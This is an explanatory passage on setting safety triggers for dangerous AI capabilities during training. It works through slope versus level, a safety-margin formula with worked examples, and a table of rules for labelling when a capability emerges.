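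The argument for triggering a safety rule on slope is that developers have less time to respond when a capability improves faster. Suppose two models score 40% on a test with a danger threshold of 60%, and one gains 0.3 points per 1% of training while the other gains 4.5. The first needs another 67% of a run to reach the threshold, and the second needs 4.4%. Calculating the time left requires the current level as well as the slope.

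Slope triggers fail when a capability appears abruptly after a flat stretch, and they can cause false alarms when a score rises quickly but stays far below any dangerous level. Past slopes can also be a poor guide to future ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. Over a year, the earlier pace would multiply task length by 3.3 and the later pace by 8. A company that planned its safeguards around the earlier pace would have much less time to prepare them than it expected.

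### Calculating a safety margin

A developer can combine the two measures by setting the trigger below the dangerous level. The gap should be at least as large as the most the score could rise before the next test:

trigger = threshold − (test interval × fastest plausible slope)

Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 60%, the developer tests after every 4% of training, and the score could plausibly rise by up to 4.5 points per 1% of training. The margin is 4 × 4.5 = 18 points, so the developer should pause training if the score reaches 42%. If the model scores 41% on one test, it should score no higher than 59% on the next.

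Curve C from the earlier worked example has this maximum slope. Tests at 72%, 76% and 80% of training would give scores of 32%, 49% and 66%. A developer with a trigger at 60% would pause only after the third test, when the model was already past the dangerous level. With the trigger at 42%, the developer would pause after the second test.

This margin is enough only if the scores are exact and the developer responds immediately. If the developer needs another 1% of training to analyse the results and stop the run, the margin grows to 5 × 4.5 = 22.5 points. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, allowing 1.645 standard errors for a score that is too low adds 3.3 points. The trigger is then 60 − 22.5 − 3.3, or about 34%.

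The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of the fastest plausible slope. If the score rose as steeply as curve B, it could be 41% at one test and 66% at the next, despite the 18-point margin. Earlier models and smaller runs can help a developer estimate the maximum slope, but the actual slope could still exceed that estimate.

More frequent tests allow a smaller margin. With a test after every 1% of training, the margin in the simple version would be 4.5 points. If the developer tested only at the start and end of the run, the formula would give a margin of 450 points, more than the whole scale. No starting score could then rule out a crossing during training.

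A wide margin also stops some runs that would never have become dangerous. The run in curve D ends at 45%, but a developer with a trigger at 42% would pause it near the end of training. Testing more often would reduce such false alarms without allowing more risk.

### What an emergence criterion should state

A criterion for emergence should include enough information to calculate both level and slope. The table gives an example for curve D, with six checkpoints and the error of 2 points used earlier.

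| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Scale and set-up | Exact match from 0% to 100%, one attempt per question, no tools |
| Mark for emergence | 50% |
| Window | The second half of training, with six evenly spaced checkpoints |
| Starting and final level | 30% and 45%, each with a 95% interval of ±3.9 points |
| Slope and its 95% interval | 0.30 points per 1% of training (0.21 to 0.39) |
| Minimum detectable slope | 0.13 points per 1% of training, with 80% probability |
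| Label | Never, as of the end of training |

The label should come from the levels, using rules that the researchers set in advance:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Already | The interval for the starting level is entirely above the mark |
| During | The starting interval is entirely below the mark, and the final interval is entirely above it |
| Never | The interval is entirely below the mark at every checkpoint in the window |
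| Undecided | Any other result |

The label "never" applies only to the training that researchers observed. Curve D gets this label although its score is still rising, so a report has to give the slope with the label. It also has to give the final level with the label "already", because a model can lose a capability during the observed window.

Under these rules, the result would be undecided if a behaviour rose above the mark and then faded, or if scores near the mark were noisy. Researchers should report a temporary rise separately. A safety rule therefore has to specify what a developer must do when the result is undecided. Otherwise, a developer could continue training simply because its test was too imprecise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cases in which the company treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule that out.
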